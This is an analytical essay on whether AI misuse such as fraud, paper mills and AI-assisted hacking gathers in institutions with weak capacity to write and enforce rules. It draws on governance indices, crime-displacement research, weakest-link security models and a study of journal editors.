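# Does AI Misuse Concentrate in Institutions Least Able to Write and Enforce Rules?

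## What is governance capacity, and how would we know that misuse follows its absence?

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal, or perhaps a small group, used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries, according to *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS. The attacker had modest technical skill and got in through login pages that were exposed to the internet and protected only by a weak password. When a network was well defended, the attacker moved on to a less protected one.

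The case fits a broader hypothesis that AI misuse gathers in, or moves to, institutions with little capacity to write rules, enforce them and monitor behaviour. Misuse here means using AI to deceive, steal or break rules, and an institution can be anything from a scientific journal or school to a company or national government. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that can write and edit prose and code, have made the hypothesis more pressing because they let people with little skill or time produce passable research papers, scam messages and hacking scripts.

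The hypothesis contains two claims that people often confuse. The first is that weak institutions suffer more misuse than strong ones. The second is that misuse moves to weak institutions when strong ones tighten their controls. The first could be true even if no offender ever moved. A journal that improves its checks simply reduces fraud if offenders stay put or quit, but it pushes some of that fraud to other journals if they move.

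### Writing rules, noticing breaches, imposing consequences

Governance capacity is an institution's ability to write rules, notice when someone breaks them and impose consequences. An institution needs all three abilities to deter offenders, and many have only one or two.

Rich governments often have rules for AI without much checking. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) surveys how the organisation's mostly wealthy members control their own departments' use of AI. All 36 countries with data had at least one guardrail, but only 14 required a risk assessment before a system went live, and 11 audited systems afterwards. Thirty had an institution in charge of AI in the public sector, but the OECD found that oversight activity centres on "guidance rather than enforcement". Only eight gave citizens a way to send feedback or complain, which is probably the cheapest way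 for a government to learn that something has gone wrong. The survey does not measure how well these countries police fraud or hacking, and the United States and Germany did not take part.

*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in a wider study of 135 countries, using evidence up to September 2025. Some 126 governments had committed to responsible AI. Where a framework was active, the study found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases, and in 45% in the Global South, its term for developing economies. Only 28 countries had set up an independent oversight body.

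Those who notice a breach may also lack the power to stop it. In November 2026 the US Federal Bureau of Investigation warned about ARTEX, an openly published hacking tool that runs on an LLM. According to Little Apple Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a local news site's copy of the notice, the developer took the code down in October after reports of criminal use, but copies, modified versions and a paid edition stayed in circulation. By early November researchers had counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, but finding the panels did not give them the power to switch them off.

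An institution can also have the power to punish misuse without the ability to detect it. The editor of a small journal who can retract any paper and ban any author without asking anyone will rarely use that power if nobody on the staff has the time or training to tell whether the data in a submission are real. A school head who can suspend pupils for cheating with a chatbot, but has no reliable way of telling who did, is in much the same position.

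### Capacity is not wealth

Governance can be weak because an institution is weakly resourced, meaning short of the money, staff or expertise that governance capacity needs, or because it has the money and chooses not to check. A predatory journal, for example, charges authors fees and does little or no checking of what it publishes. Its natural customers include paper mills, businesses that sell mass-produced, low-quality or fabricated research papers, or authorship of them. Such a journal may be very profitable, and because its profits depend on the missing checks, a grant for better screening software would not lead it to check more.

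Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, scored 40 countries on 43 indicators and found that richer countries generally scored higher, though some poorer countries scored high and some richer ones did not. They class Ireland, Israel and New Zealand as "Governance Shortfallers", countries whose AI research and industry have grown faster than their rules. Part of each country's total comes from things like data centres, supercomputers and private AI investment, which rich countries have more of however well they govern, so a good deal of the link between wealth and the total score is built into the index. On the part that covers governance instruments alone, high-income countries still averaged 58 points against 38 for middle-income ones.

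Egypt shows how much a country's scores on different parts of governance capacity can differ. It received a perfect 100 for policy capacity in the 2025 Government AI Readiness Index, published by the consultancy Oxford Insights, but ranked 51st of 195 countries overall, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*. The United Kingdom, Serbia and Australia received the same policy score. Evidently a government does not have to be rich to write a good AI policy, but the policy score does not measure whether anyone in Egypt checks compliance.

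Where an active framework covered a policy area, binding rules applied in 22% of cases in the Global South and 58% in the North. Two people who wrote forewords for Adams and colleagues disagree about why protections are weak in poorer countries. Robert Opp, chief digital officer of the UN Development Programme, attributes low implementation scores to structural conditions such as infrastructure, financing, technical skill and bargaining power. Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a charitable funder, thinks a capacity deficit is the wrong explanation. Dhar notes that Peru has written a comprehensive binding AI law and that Uruguay has given platform workers the right to organise. In Dhar's view, such countries lack leverage over foreign companies whose technology they depend on and cannot replace.

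Opp also lists bargaining power, so the two views are similar, and Dhar is arguing from experience rather than from a test. But if Dhar is right, training more inspectors will achieve little in a country whose main AI suppliers can ignore the inspectors.

### What the published indices score

Cross-country tests of the hypothesis will use an index, and the existing ones mostly score rules on paper. They are useful for comparing those rules, but a high score does not show that a government catches offenders.

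The most widely cited measure is probably the Government AI Readiness Index. For the 2025 edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) rated 195 countries on 69 indicators in six groups: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. They ask how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public, which is a different question from whether it can stop misuse. The governance group covers whether a government has clear principles and promotes them, including through its own practices. A country's rank also depends partly on how much it publishes. China rose from 23rd to 8th place in one year, in part because more evidence had become available, and Iida and colleagues think its true position is even higher because limited transparency makes the country hard to measure from outside.

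The bias toward written policy is easier to see in the AGILE Index, because Zeng and colleagues publish their scoring rules. A country gets 100 points for having a national AI strategy and zero for having none. All 40 countries have one, so they all score the same on that indicator. A comprehensive AI law in force earns 100 points and a public draft earns 50. One of the index's four parts is titled "AI Governance Effectiveness", but it covers public understanding of AI, social acceptance, inclusivity, the openness of models and datasets, and research output. None of its indicators counts investigations, fines or systems that regulators forced off the market. Middle-income countries score slightly higher on this part than high-income ones, 46 to 43.

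Adams and colleagues come closest to what the hypothesis needs, because they look for evidence that policies have been carried out and separate binding rules from voluntary ones. But they acknowledge in their methodology document, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), that the scores do not directly assess whether the measures achieve their aims.

Scores based on documents will probably become less informative over time, because having a formal AI strategy reveals very little about a government once nearly every government has one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, reports that more countries adopt such strategies each year, with particular momentum among lower-income economies.

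A governance index also measures at the wrong scale, because it gives one number to a whole country while fraud happens at a particular journal and ransomware hits a particular school. Testing the hypothesis requires measuring the capacity gradient, the differences in governance capacity across comparable institutions from strongest to weakest. Within one country, that gradient may be steeper than the difference between two national averages.

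### Four places to be weak

The claim that misuse follows weak governance is vague until we specify whose governance is weak. An act of misuse can pass through four places, and governance may be strong at one and absent at another.

The offender may be based somewhere with weak enforcement, such as a university that never investigates its own researchers or a territory where the police leave fraud gangs alone. In the firewall case, Amazon identified the attacker's language but not their location, so nobody can tell from its report whether lax policing at home played a part.

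The offender also uses an AI service, which may have tight controls, loose ones or none. ARTEX is the extreme case, because a developer who has published the code cannot recall copies of it. The firewall attacker used commercial products from at least two LLM providers.

The offender also exploits an outlet or territory, such as the journal that prints a fabricated paper. A company can exploit a country in this way through regulatory arbitrage, which means choosing a location, legal form or supplier to fall under lighter rules.

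The last institution to consider is the victim. In September 2026 criminals stole financial data from a group of British schools using ransomware, which is software that locks or steals an organisation's data so that criminals can demand payment (Coker, 2026, *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate*). Investigators at the security firm Bitdefender concluded that a person picked the objectives while an AI agent did the repetitive work, read the results and retried whatever failed. Bitdefender called it the first case of its kind (Woollacott, 2026, *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities*). Schools plausibly have little money for security, but one attack cannot show that criminals prefer such victims.

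Confusing the institutions where researchers work with those that publish them can hide a real pattern. Suppose researchers at strict universities buy fabricated papers and place them in predatory journals. Sorting the papers by journal will show them concentrated where governance is weak. An equally accurate count by the researchers' university will show no pattern, or the opposite one, and may lead someone to reject the hypothesis.

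The weakness can also lie with a supplier that many victims share. Amazon noticed clusters of compromised firewalls that appeared to have been set up by managed service providers, companies that run computer systems for others. In one ARTEX campaign, attackers who had compromised customers of a cloud backup product then attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 connected organisations, some of which may have had excellent rules of their own.

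### Concentration, general growth, displacement

Reports of a surge in AI misuse at a weak institution can reflect concentration, general growth, or displacement. Concentration means that the rate of misuse per opportunity is higher at some institutions than at others. General growth means that misuse is rising everywhere, including at strong institutions. Displacement means that misuse moves elsewhere because one institution has become harder to exploit.

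The difference is easier to see with invented figures. In this example, a strong and a weak journal each publish 1,000 papers a year, and we count the papers that are actually fraudulent at each before and after the strong journal tightens its checks.

| What happened | Strong journal | Weak journal |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration, no change | 20, then 20 | 100, then 100 |
| General growth | 20, then 40 | 100, then 200 |
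| Displacement | 20, then 5 | 100, then 115 |
| Fraudsters give up | 20, then 5 | 100, then 100 |

The weak journal has the higher rate in every row, so concentration alone doesn't show whether anyone has moved between journals. The weak journal's largest rise, a doubling, comes from general growth, where nobody has moved. Displacement adds only 15 papers to its 100, and a reader who looked at the weak journal alone could easily miss it. Comparing the two journals reveals displacement, because the strong journal's figure falls while the weak journal's rises.

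A country's share of AI incidents can fall while its number of incidents rises, so a falling share is often misread as misuse moving elsewhere. Zeng and colleagues report that the United States accounted for 31% of documented AI incidents in 2023 and 27% in 2024. American incidents rose by 80% over the year, while the worldwide total rose by 104%. In these records, incidents increased both in the United States and elsewhere, but faster elsewhere, and there is no sign that misuse moved out of the United States.

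Raw counts have a similar problem. THE Journal's *Global Ransomware Attacks Rise 23% in Q3* (2026), citing figures from the security firm NCC Group, reports that ransomware activity worldwide rose 23% in the third quarter of 2026, with the largest share in North America and Europe. Few would expect to find the world's weakest institutions in either region, but both have many organisations with computers to lock and money to pay a ransom. Without the number of potential targets in each region, we can't tell where a given organisation runs the greater risk.

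Amazon's evidence that the firewall attacker moved on to softer targets and succeeded where defences were poor supports concentration, but it does not show displacement. Displacement would require a victim who would have been spared if the stronger network had been easier to break into. The attacker was scanning the internet automatically, so the softer networks were probably already targets, and nothing in Amazon's account suggests that the well-defended networks had recently become harder to break into.

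### Detection bias

Records count only the fraudulent papers that someone caught, whereas the table assumed that the true number was known. This is the worst difficulty in testing the hypothesis. It leads to detection bias, the distortion that arises when recorded misuse depends on how hard an institution looks for it.

The two invented journals have 1,000 papers each. The weak one has 100 fraudulent papers and catches 5% of them, so it retracts 5. The strong one has 20 and catches half, so it retracts 10. Ranking them by retractions makes the strong journal look twice as bad, though fraud is five times as common at the weak one.

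Recorded misuse equals the number of opportunities times the true rate of misuse times the share caught. If two journals handle the same number of papers, and the weak journal has five times the strong journal's fraud rate but one-tenth its detection rate, the weak journal will record 5 × 1/10 = 1/2 as much fraud. The weak journal records less fraud whenever the strong journal's advantage in catching fraud is larger than its advantage in avoiding it.

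This is worse than ordinary measurement error, which would add noise but no bias. Noticing breaches is one of the three parts of governance capacity, so the quality that should explain misuse also determines how much of it is recorded. This biases institutions' own records against the hypothesis. It also distorts trends. If the strong journal starts catching 90% of its fraudulent papers instead of half, its retractions rise from 10 to 18 in a year even though the amount of fraud hasn't changed, and the increase could be mistaken for a growing problem.

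The AGILE Index's "AI Risk Exposure" measure counts the AI incidents recorded for each country in public databases and treats a lower count as better. Middle-income countries as a group do well on it. Some of them may really have fewer incidents, since they may use less AI. But Adams and colleagues point out that many harms stay hidden because people have no accessible way to report them. A country where victims have nobody to complain to will look safe on a measure like this, so the incident counts could easily make misuse look less common where governance is weak, even if it is more common there.

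Outside investigators can introduce the opposite error. A volunteer looking for fabricated papers will sensibly start with journals that already have a bad reputation and will find many there, but we don't know how many the same effort would have found at a respected journal. Evidence from outsiders corrects the bias only if they search equally hard everywhere.

### Four tests

These difficulties suggest four tests for evidence that misuse follows weak governance. Few studies will pass all four, but one that passes one or two can still be useful.

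If misuse follows weak governance, weaker institutions should have a higher rate of misuse per opportunity. Measuring that rate requires a denominator, such as the number of papers published, payments processed or firewalls with a login page on the open internet. Amazon found clusters of compromised devices in several mostly poorer regions, including West Africa and South Asia, but also in Northern Europe, so the pattern does not fully match poverty. Without knowing how many such firewalls each region has, we cannot use these findings as evidence for or against the hypothesis.

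The measure of misuse should not depend on what the institution itself detects. An outsider might run the same check on every journal's papers, or ask a random sample of people whether they have lost money to fraud, even if they never reported it to the police. Records left by offenders are even better. Amazon learned of this campaign because the attacker had left plans and victims' files unprotected on a publicly accessible server, so its evidence can include victims who never noticed the intrusion. But such evidence comes from careless criminals, and careful ones may choose their targets differently.

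A comparison should also control for incentives, language and wealth. A university that pays a bonus for every publication will attract fabricated papers even if its checks are good. Researchers who write in a second language have an honest reason to rely on an LLM, so traces of AI in their prose may reflect translation rather than misconduct. Wealth can reduce misuse, because a rich organisation can afford better defences, or increase it, because a rich organisation is a more attractive target. But removing every effect of wealth would also remove part of the effect of governance capacity, because money pays for the staff who notice breaches. A cleaner design compares institutions with similar budgets and different habits of checking.

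Evidence that passes these three tests supports concentration. To support displacement, it must also show that misuse fell soon after the stronger institution tightened its controls, then rose by a roughly comparable amount at a weaker one. The best evidence is that the same offenders moved, as when a paper mill shut out of one journal reappears in another. If nobody can trace the offenders, it helps to compare the trend at a third journal that is also weak but in a field the mill does not serve. If fraud rises just as steeply there, general growth is the more likely explanation.

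## Why would misuse move to weaker institutions, and when would it not?

In a 1968 paper reprinted in his *Crime and Punishment* (1974), the economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of why people offend. Becker assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view, criminals have much the same motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose. An offender who meets better checks at one institution will then make the same comparison for the next, and may either move there or decide that no available option is worth the trouble.

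### What one attempt is worth

In Becker's notation, the expected utility of an offence is p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y). Y is the income from the offence, p is the probability of conviction, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U is how much the offender values a given amount of money. The offender collects Y either way and pays f only if convicted.

This formula takes it for granted that the offence itself comes off. Most scam messages fail, so for AI misuse it is more useful to write the sum for a single attempt:

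payoff = chance of success × value − expected penalty − cost of the attempt

The expected penalty for misuse is the probability of punishment times its size. An institution's checks lower the chance that misuse succeeds, and its ability to notice breaches and impose consequences raises the expected penalty. Noticing breaches may matter more than punishing them severely. Becker cites estimates from US state data on seven serious crimes, in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect on the number of offences than the severity of the punishment did.

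In an invented example, success against a strong target is worth 10, 2% of attempts succeed, and the expected penalty per attempt is 0.05. Success against a weak target is worth only 2, but half of all attempts succeed and the expected penalty is 0.01. Before subtracting the cost of the attempt, an attempt on the strong target is worth 0.02 × 10 − 0.05 = 0.15, and an attempt on the weak one is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.01 = 0.99.

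| Cost of one attempt | Payoff at the strong target | Payoff at the weak target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.85 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | −0.35 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.89 |

If an attempt costs 1, a rational offender targets neither the weak institution nor the strong one. At 0.5 only the weak one is worth targeting, and at 0.1 both are. So if AI mainly makes attempts cheaper, misuse should reach weak institutions first and strong ones later, and concentration may be temporary. A researcher who collected data when attempts cost 0.5 would find misuse only at the weak institution. Another who collected data at 0.1 would find it at both, and might wrongly conclude that the earlier finding was mistaken.

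Cheaper attempts favour the weak target, but this prediction could change if AI also makes offenders more skilful. The success rate at the weak target can at most double, from 50% to 100%, which would make an attempt worth 1.99 before costs. The strong target's success rate has much more room to rise. If AI raised it from 2% to 25%, an attempt there would be worth 2.45, making the strong institution the better target.

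### When tightening makes offenders move

The table shows which targets are worth attacking at a given cost, but not whether offenders move between them. To see how displacement could happen, suppose the strong target used to have lax checks and 20% of attempts on it succeeded. An attempt on it was then worth 1.95 before costs, compared with 0.99 for the weak target, so an offender with time for only one target would have picked the strong one. Then the strong institution tightens its checks and the success rate drops to 2%.

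If each attempt costs 1, the offender gives up, since neither target is profitable any more. If each attempt costs 0.5, the offender moves to the weak target and earns 0.49 per attempt instead of 1.45. So the same improvement in checks can end the misuse or move it elsewhere, depending on the cost of an attempt. In this example, AI lowers that cost enough that offenders who would have quit move instead.

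Offenders move to weaker institutions only if they can make a limited number of attempts. An offender who can automate everything was already attacking both the strong and the weak institution at a cost of 0.5, because both were profitable. When the strong institution tightens its controls, this offender stops attacking it and continues at the weak one as before, so misuse there does not increase.

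A paper mill needs one journal to accept its fabricated manuscript, and after each rejection it submits the manuscript elsewhere. Displacement is therefore more plausible when offenders have one thing to place than when they attack everything within reach, as the firewall attacker who scanned the internet more or less did.

### When checkers cannot keep up

So far we have assumed that an institution's chance of stopping an attempt stays the same however many attempts arrive. Becker's paper gives a reason it might fall. Becker approximates the output of police and courts by the number of convictions, A = p × O, where p is the probability of conviction and O is the number of offences. Since p = A/O, the probability of conviction falls if offences multiply while the number of convictions the system can handle stays the same.

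The same arithmetic applies to a journal, a bank's fraud desk or a preprint server, which posts papers before peer review. Suppose a small journal receives 40 submissions a month and can check 50, while a large one receives 400 and can check 500. Both have the same spare capacity in proportion to their size. If a paper mill uses an LLM to send 100 extra manuscripts to each, the large journal can still check all 500 submissions, but the small one can check only 50 of its 140.

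The small journal reaches the limit sooner because the number of fake papers doesn't depend on the journal's size. If they had arrived in proportion to size, tripling submissions at both journals, each would have checked 42%. So the claim that small institutions overload first depends on offenders not scaling their efforts to the target, which seems reasonable when an extra manuscript costs almost nothing to produce.

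Overload also encourages more misuse. As an institution checks a smaller share of what it receives, attempts become more likely to succeed and the expected penalty falls, so more attempts become worth making and the share checked falls again. This continues until somebody adds checkers or the offenders run out of things to send. Detection bias worsens too, because the number of cases an overloaded institution records can level off while the real number keeps rising.

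Strong institutions can also become attractive targets. Suppose the strong target in the table has a low success rate only because it checks every attempt. If it has to let one attempt in ten through unchecked, and every unchecked attempt succeeds, the overall success rate rises from 2% to 11.8%. At a cost of 0.5, the expected return on an attempt is then 1.18 − 0.05 − 0.5 = 0.63, which is more than the weak target offers. A reputation for good checking gives little protection to an institution that cannot check everything, and the high value of its prize makes any gap more harmful.

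### What happened when police targeted street crime

In 1979 the criminologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed what became routine activity theory. They argued that a crime needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian, all in the same place at the same time. They used this idea to explain why crime in the United States rose after the Second World War even as incomes grew. People spent more time away from home, which left houses unguarded, and valuable goods became lighter and so easier to steal.

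A guardian can be an editor or a fraud analyst as well as a police officer. The theory gives a reason to expect concentration where guardians are missing, but it doesn't settle what offenders do when a guardian turns up. In a 1976 paper, Thomas Reppetto described how offenders might respond to prevention by changing the place, time, target, method or type of crime. Many people concluded that prevention was largely futile, since the police could only move crime around.

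*The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2010) describes a test in Jersey City, New Jersey, of whether crackdowns push crime into nearby areas. Police cracked down on one small area known for prostitution and another known for drugs and violent crime. Around each target, the researchers marked out two catchment areas, one immediately next to it and one a little further out, and officers had instructions not to give either extra attention. Twelve trained observers made more than 6,000 observations of 20 minutes each, before, during and after the crackdowns. Because the observers counted what they saw on the street, the results did not depend on how many arrests the police chose to make.

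In the first month, visible prostitution in the target area fell by almost 70%, from about three events per observation to one. It also fell in the catchment areas, by between 38% and 64% after adjustment for citywide trends, whereas it would have risen there if it had moved around the corner. Criminologists call this spread of protection to untargeted places a diffusion of benefits. At the other site, drug activity fell by 55% in the first month. It also fell in the surrounding streets, but there was less of it there to begin with, and those declines were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

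Interviews with people the police had arrested helped explain why so few moved. Only three of the prostitutes (9.7%) and six of the drug arrestees (11.8%) reported taking their business elsewhere. Most lived close to where they worked and knew the area. Dealers feared violence if they moved onto someone else's turf. Offenders also did not know how far the crackdown extended, so it made sense to avoid the next block too. Some adapted without moving, for instance by arranging to meet clients in advance instead of waiting on the street.

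The study had no comparison sites, only the adjustment for citywide trends, and it could detect movement to nearby streets but not across the city. The researchers had also planned a third site with a lot of burglary, but dropped it because the police did not carry out the measures there consistently. That site would have been useful here because a burglar, unlike a dealer, doesn't need customers who know where to come, and is probably more like an online offender. The team's journal article, *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?* (2006), limits its conclusion to markets in drugs and prostitution.

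*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviews a broader set of evidence, 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention. This means changes to the setting of a crime, such as better locks or identity checks, and it is closer than a police crackdown to what a journal or bank does. Across 574 examinations, the review found signs of displacement in 26% and signs of diffusion in 27%. In 13 studies that allowed a comparison, displacement to other places tended to be smaller than the reduction in crime from the measure.

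The 26% is the share of examinations that showed signs of displacement, not the share of crime that moved. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, and many of the original evaluations were too weakly designed to show confidently whether it had occurred.

The result also varies with the kind of movement. In a guide for police, Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, breaks the figures down by type:

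| Type of change | Examinations | Displacement | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Type of target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Diffusion of protection was more common than displacement only for place, where it depends on physical closeness to the measure. For every other type, displacement was more common. This weakens the case for expecting protection to spread between institutions that are not physically close to each other.

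Earlier reviews also found that displacement was usually partial or absent, though the evidence was less decisive than their summaries suggest. Guerette reports that 91% of the 33 studies in one review found little or no displacement. In another review, 40% of 55 studies found none, so presumably most found some.

Offenders sometimes move. Foot patrols in Newark, New Jersey, displaced robberies, and *When Crime Moves Where Does It Go?* (Hatten and Piza, 2022) examined which features of a place were associated with receiving them. The governance hypothesis depends on whether displaced crime goes where guardianship is weakest, a question criminologists were surprisingly slow to ask. *Moving Social Disorder Around Which Corner?* (Wyckoff, 2011) noted that researchers often explained the movement by the guardians, offenders and targets nearby, but that nobody had systematically tested the explanation.

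### Does this carry over to online offences?

The reasons offenders stayed put in Jersey City mostly don't apply online. A paper mill isn't based near the journals it exploits, and no rival will attack it for submitting to another one. Guerette adds that offenders tend to stick to methods they know and need time to scout new territory, but LLMs reduce the need for skill, and automated scanning does much of the scouting. The payoff model leads to the same conclusion, because the effort of an attempt includes finding and learning a new target, and moving is easy when that takes almost no effort.

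Studies of street crime may also undercount this kind of displacement. Guerette warns that researchers can miss offenders who move to another jurisdiction or switch to a crime that is hard to detect, such as internet fraud. Some burglars and thieves who seemed to have quit may have started committing crimes online.

On the other hand, some of the reasons offenders give up rather than move elsewhere also apply to AI misuse. Guerette points out that a casual shoplifter who meets new security at the local supermarket is unlikely to travel to a distant one. Similarly, few students who cheat with chatbots would change schools because theirs had introduced handwritten exams. Such offenders take easy opportunities, and what they want is often unavailable elsewhere.

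Offline financial crime also moved less than one might expect. After banks tightened security at cash machines in New York and Los Angeles in the early 1990s, crime at the machines fell, with no evidence of a shift to bank robbery or other robbery. New identity checks greatly reduced cheque fraud in Sweden without any visible rise in a range of other crimes. These offenders wanted money, as online fraudsters do, and did not obviously move elsewhere, though evaluators can only find displacement in the crimes they examine.

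Uncertainty could also protect institutions online. A mill that has a batch of papers rejected may not know whether other journals use the same screening software, much as offenders in Jersey City did not know where the crackdown stopped. But this protection probably fades faster online, because the mill can easily find out by submitting one more paper, whereas a dealer who tests the next street risks arrest.

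The evidence from street crime shows that displacement is not inevitable, but it is a poor guide to how often professional offenders with AI tools will move. They probably move more often than the reviews found, though casual offenders may not.

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that rules which sort AI systems by level of risk tend to displace harm rather than eliminate it, from regulated domains to unregulated ones and from visible actors to opaque ones. This is plausible, and Paz is right that a regulator who watches only the regulated domain would mistake displacement for success. But Paz offers no measurements, and critics of the police were just as confident about crime displacement before anyone measured it. Estimating the size of the effect requires data on each kind of misuse.

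### When one weak defender endangers everyone

In some systems, a weak institution endangers everyone, not only itself. The economist Jack Hirshleifer analysed such systems in 1983 as a problem of public goods, which are things that benefit people whether or not they helped pay for them. Economists had usually assumed that the supply of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer added the weakest-link case, in which the supply equals the smallest contribution, and the best-shot case, in which it equals the largest. The standard example of a weakest link is a low-lying island where each household maintains the sea wall on its own land, so the lowest stretch of wall determines whether the island floods.

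Free riding means relying on other people's contributions instead of making your own. Hirshleifer showed that weakest-link systems should suffer least from it, because a household that skimps on its wall floods itself and no neighbour can make up the difference. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found that volunteers free rode less under weakest-link rules than under best-shot ones, as predicted.

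Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies Hirshleifer's three cases to computer security. In the weakest-link case, the probability that the system works depends on the smallest effort any defender makes. No defender will do more than the least careful one, because extra effort would not make the system more reliable. Varian concludes that when defenders differ, the one who gains least from a working system relative to the cost of effort determines how reliable it is.

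An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the system works with probability P = 1 − e^(−x), where x is the smaller of the two defenders' efforts, and each defender gains 1 if it works. A unit of effort costs the strong defender 0.1 and the weak one 0.5. Each would raise their effort until another unit added less to the probability than its cost, c. That happens when e^(−x) = c, which gives a probability of 1 − c.

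The strong defender would therefore like the system to work 90% of the time, but the weak one stops at 50%, so both get 50%. Their combined gain is highest at 70%, where 2e^(−x) = 0.1 + 0.5. Moving from 50% to 70% would leave the strong defender better off by about 0.15 and the weak one worse off by about 0.06, so the strong defender could make up the weak one's loss and still gain.

The shortfall comes from differences in capacity among defenders, not from their number alone. If all defenders were identical, there would be no shortfall, however many there were. When they differ, adding more increases the shortfall, because each newcomer may be weaker than any existing defender. In the example, adding a third defender with a cost of 0.6 would lower the figure to 40%.

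Varian also compares legal rules for fixing this. Making whoever fails pay for the damage is not always enough. A negligence rule works better. Under this rule, a court sets a standard of care at the socially best level, and a defender who falls short pays for the other's losses. In the model, this makes it worthwhile for everyone to meet the standard. A school or small clinic that could not pay damages would have much less reason to meet it, so the rule works better for members that can afford care but skimp on it than for those with few resources.

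When Varian adds an attacker, the result depends on each side's ratio of cost to benefit. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender needs only enough effort to keep it that way. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to make the maximum effort they can and still faces attacks. AI that cuts the attacker's costs can move a system from the first case to the second even if nothing changes for the defender. An institution that can make little effort, because it has one overworked technician, will then be in serious trouble.

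The weakest-link model fits best where access to one institution gives access to others, as in the ARTEX campaign, which spread through a cloud backup product. It fits journals less well, because a fabricated paper in a weak journal doesn't make a strong journal's papers less reliable, at least until someone cites it.

A connection of that sort also changes the attacker's expected gain. If one in five successful break-ins at the weak target from the table also gives access to the strong one, success at the weak target is worth 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4 rather than 2. At a cost of 1, the expected result of an attempt rises from a loss of 0.01 to a gain of 0.5 × 4 − 0.01 − 1 = 0.99. An offender who had no reason to attack the weak institution for its own sake would attack it to reach its partner.

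## Do paper mills move on when a journal or database shuts them out?

Displacement should be more likely in scientific publishing than in other areas of AI misuse, because a paper mill can submit a paper rejected by one journal to another. Publishing also leaves unusually good records. Journals keep dated lists of everything they publish, some name the editor who accepted each paper, and one business has advertised on its website the journals it can get papers into.

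### The weakest journal that still counts

Brokers connect paper mills and their customers with journals that will print the papers, and some mills act as their own brokers. The most useful contact for either is a compromised editor, who will accept a paper regardless of its content. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) cites reports of mill agents trying to bribe editors and of mills taking over the whole editorial process at some journals.

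Paper mill buyers want publications that their employers will count. Some academic employers count only articles in journals listed in Scopus or Web of Science, the two main commercial bibliographic databases. A paper in an unlisted journal is nearly useless to a buyer with such an employer, however easy it was to publish.

As an invented example, suppose a paper in a top journal is worth 10 to the buyer, but only one fabricated manuscript in a thousand gets through. A weak journal in Scopus is worth 2 and accepts half of them. An unlisted journal prints anything, but a paper there is worth only 0.05. One attempt is then worth, on average, 0.01 at the top journal, 1 at the weak listed journal and 0.05 at the unlisted one. The best target is therefore the weakest journal that still counts. Fraud bought for promotion should peak just above the line where papers stop counting, so anyone who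 ranks journals by governance capacity and expects fraud to rise steadily toward the bottom will probably be misled.

Deindexing, the removal of a journal from such a database, moves that line. If Scopus drops the weak journal in the example, the value of an attempt there falls from 1 to 0.025. A mill then has a strong reason to leave, even though the journal's checks haven't changed.

A database listing is valuable enough that some mills take over a listed journal. Richardson and colleagues call a journal hijacked when a mill has gained complete editorial control over a once legitimate title and its listed content. The mill can then publish papers without persuading an editor to accept them.

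### Editors on the inside

Most journals are not hijacked, so a mill usually needs help from somebody on the staff. Richardson and colleagues tested whether particular editors let in more bad papers than chance would explain. They used PLOS ONE, a large open-access journal that names the editor who handled each article. Since 2006 it had published 276,956 articles and retracted 702. For each of its 18,329 editors, they calculated the expected number of retractions based on the articles the editor had accepted and the journal's retraction rate in those years. They then calculated how likely the actual number was to occur by chance, correcting for the thousands of tests.

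Twenty-two editors had significantly more retractions than expected. Another test flagged 33 editors, some of them among the 22, whose articles drew too many comments on PubPeer, a website where readers mostly report problems. The researchers also flagged people whose own submissions went unusually often to flagged editors. In all, they flagged 45 editors, or 0.25% of the total, who had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles and 30.2% of its retracted ones. These figures imply that the journal retracted about 6% of the articles these editors accepted, against 0.2% for everyone else.

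Some of that gap exists because the researchers chose these editors partly for their retractions. An editor in a field with a lot of fraud would also have more retractions without doing anything wrong, and the researchers had enough data to check this only in cell biology, where the result held. These explanations account less well for the pattern of who handled whose papers. More than half of the 45 had written articles that PLOS ONE retracted. One group, active between 2020 and 2023 and based in four countries, sent most of their submissions to each other. PLOS has since retracted more than half of the articles that group accepted, with nearly identical notices.

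All these editors worked for the same journal under the same written rules, so differences between journals in wealth or policy can't explain the result. Governance capacity evidently varies within institutions as well as between them, and a mill that finds one willing editor can get papers into a fairly strong journal as if it were a weak one.

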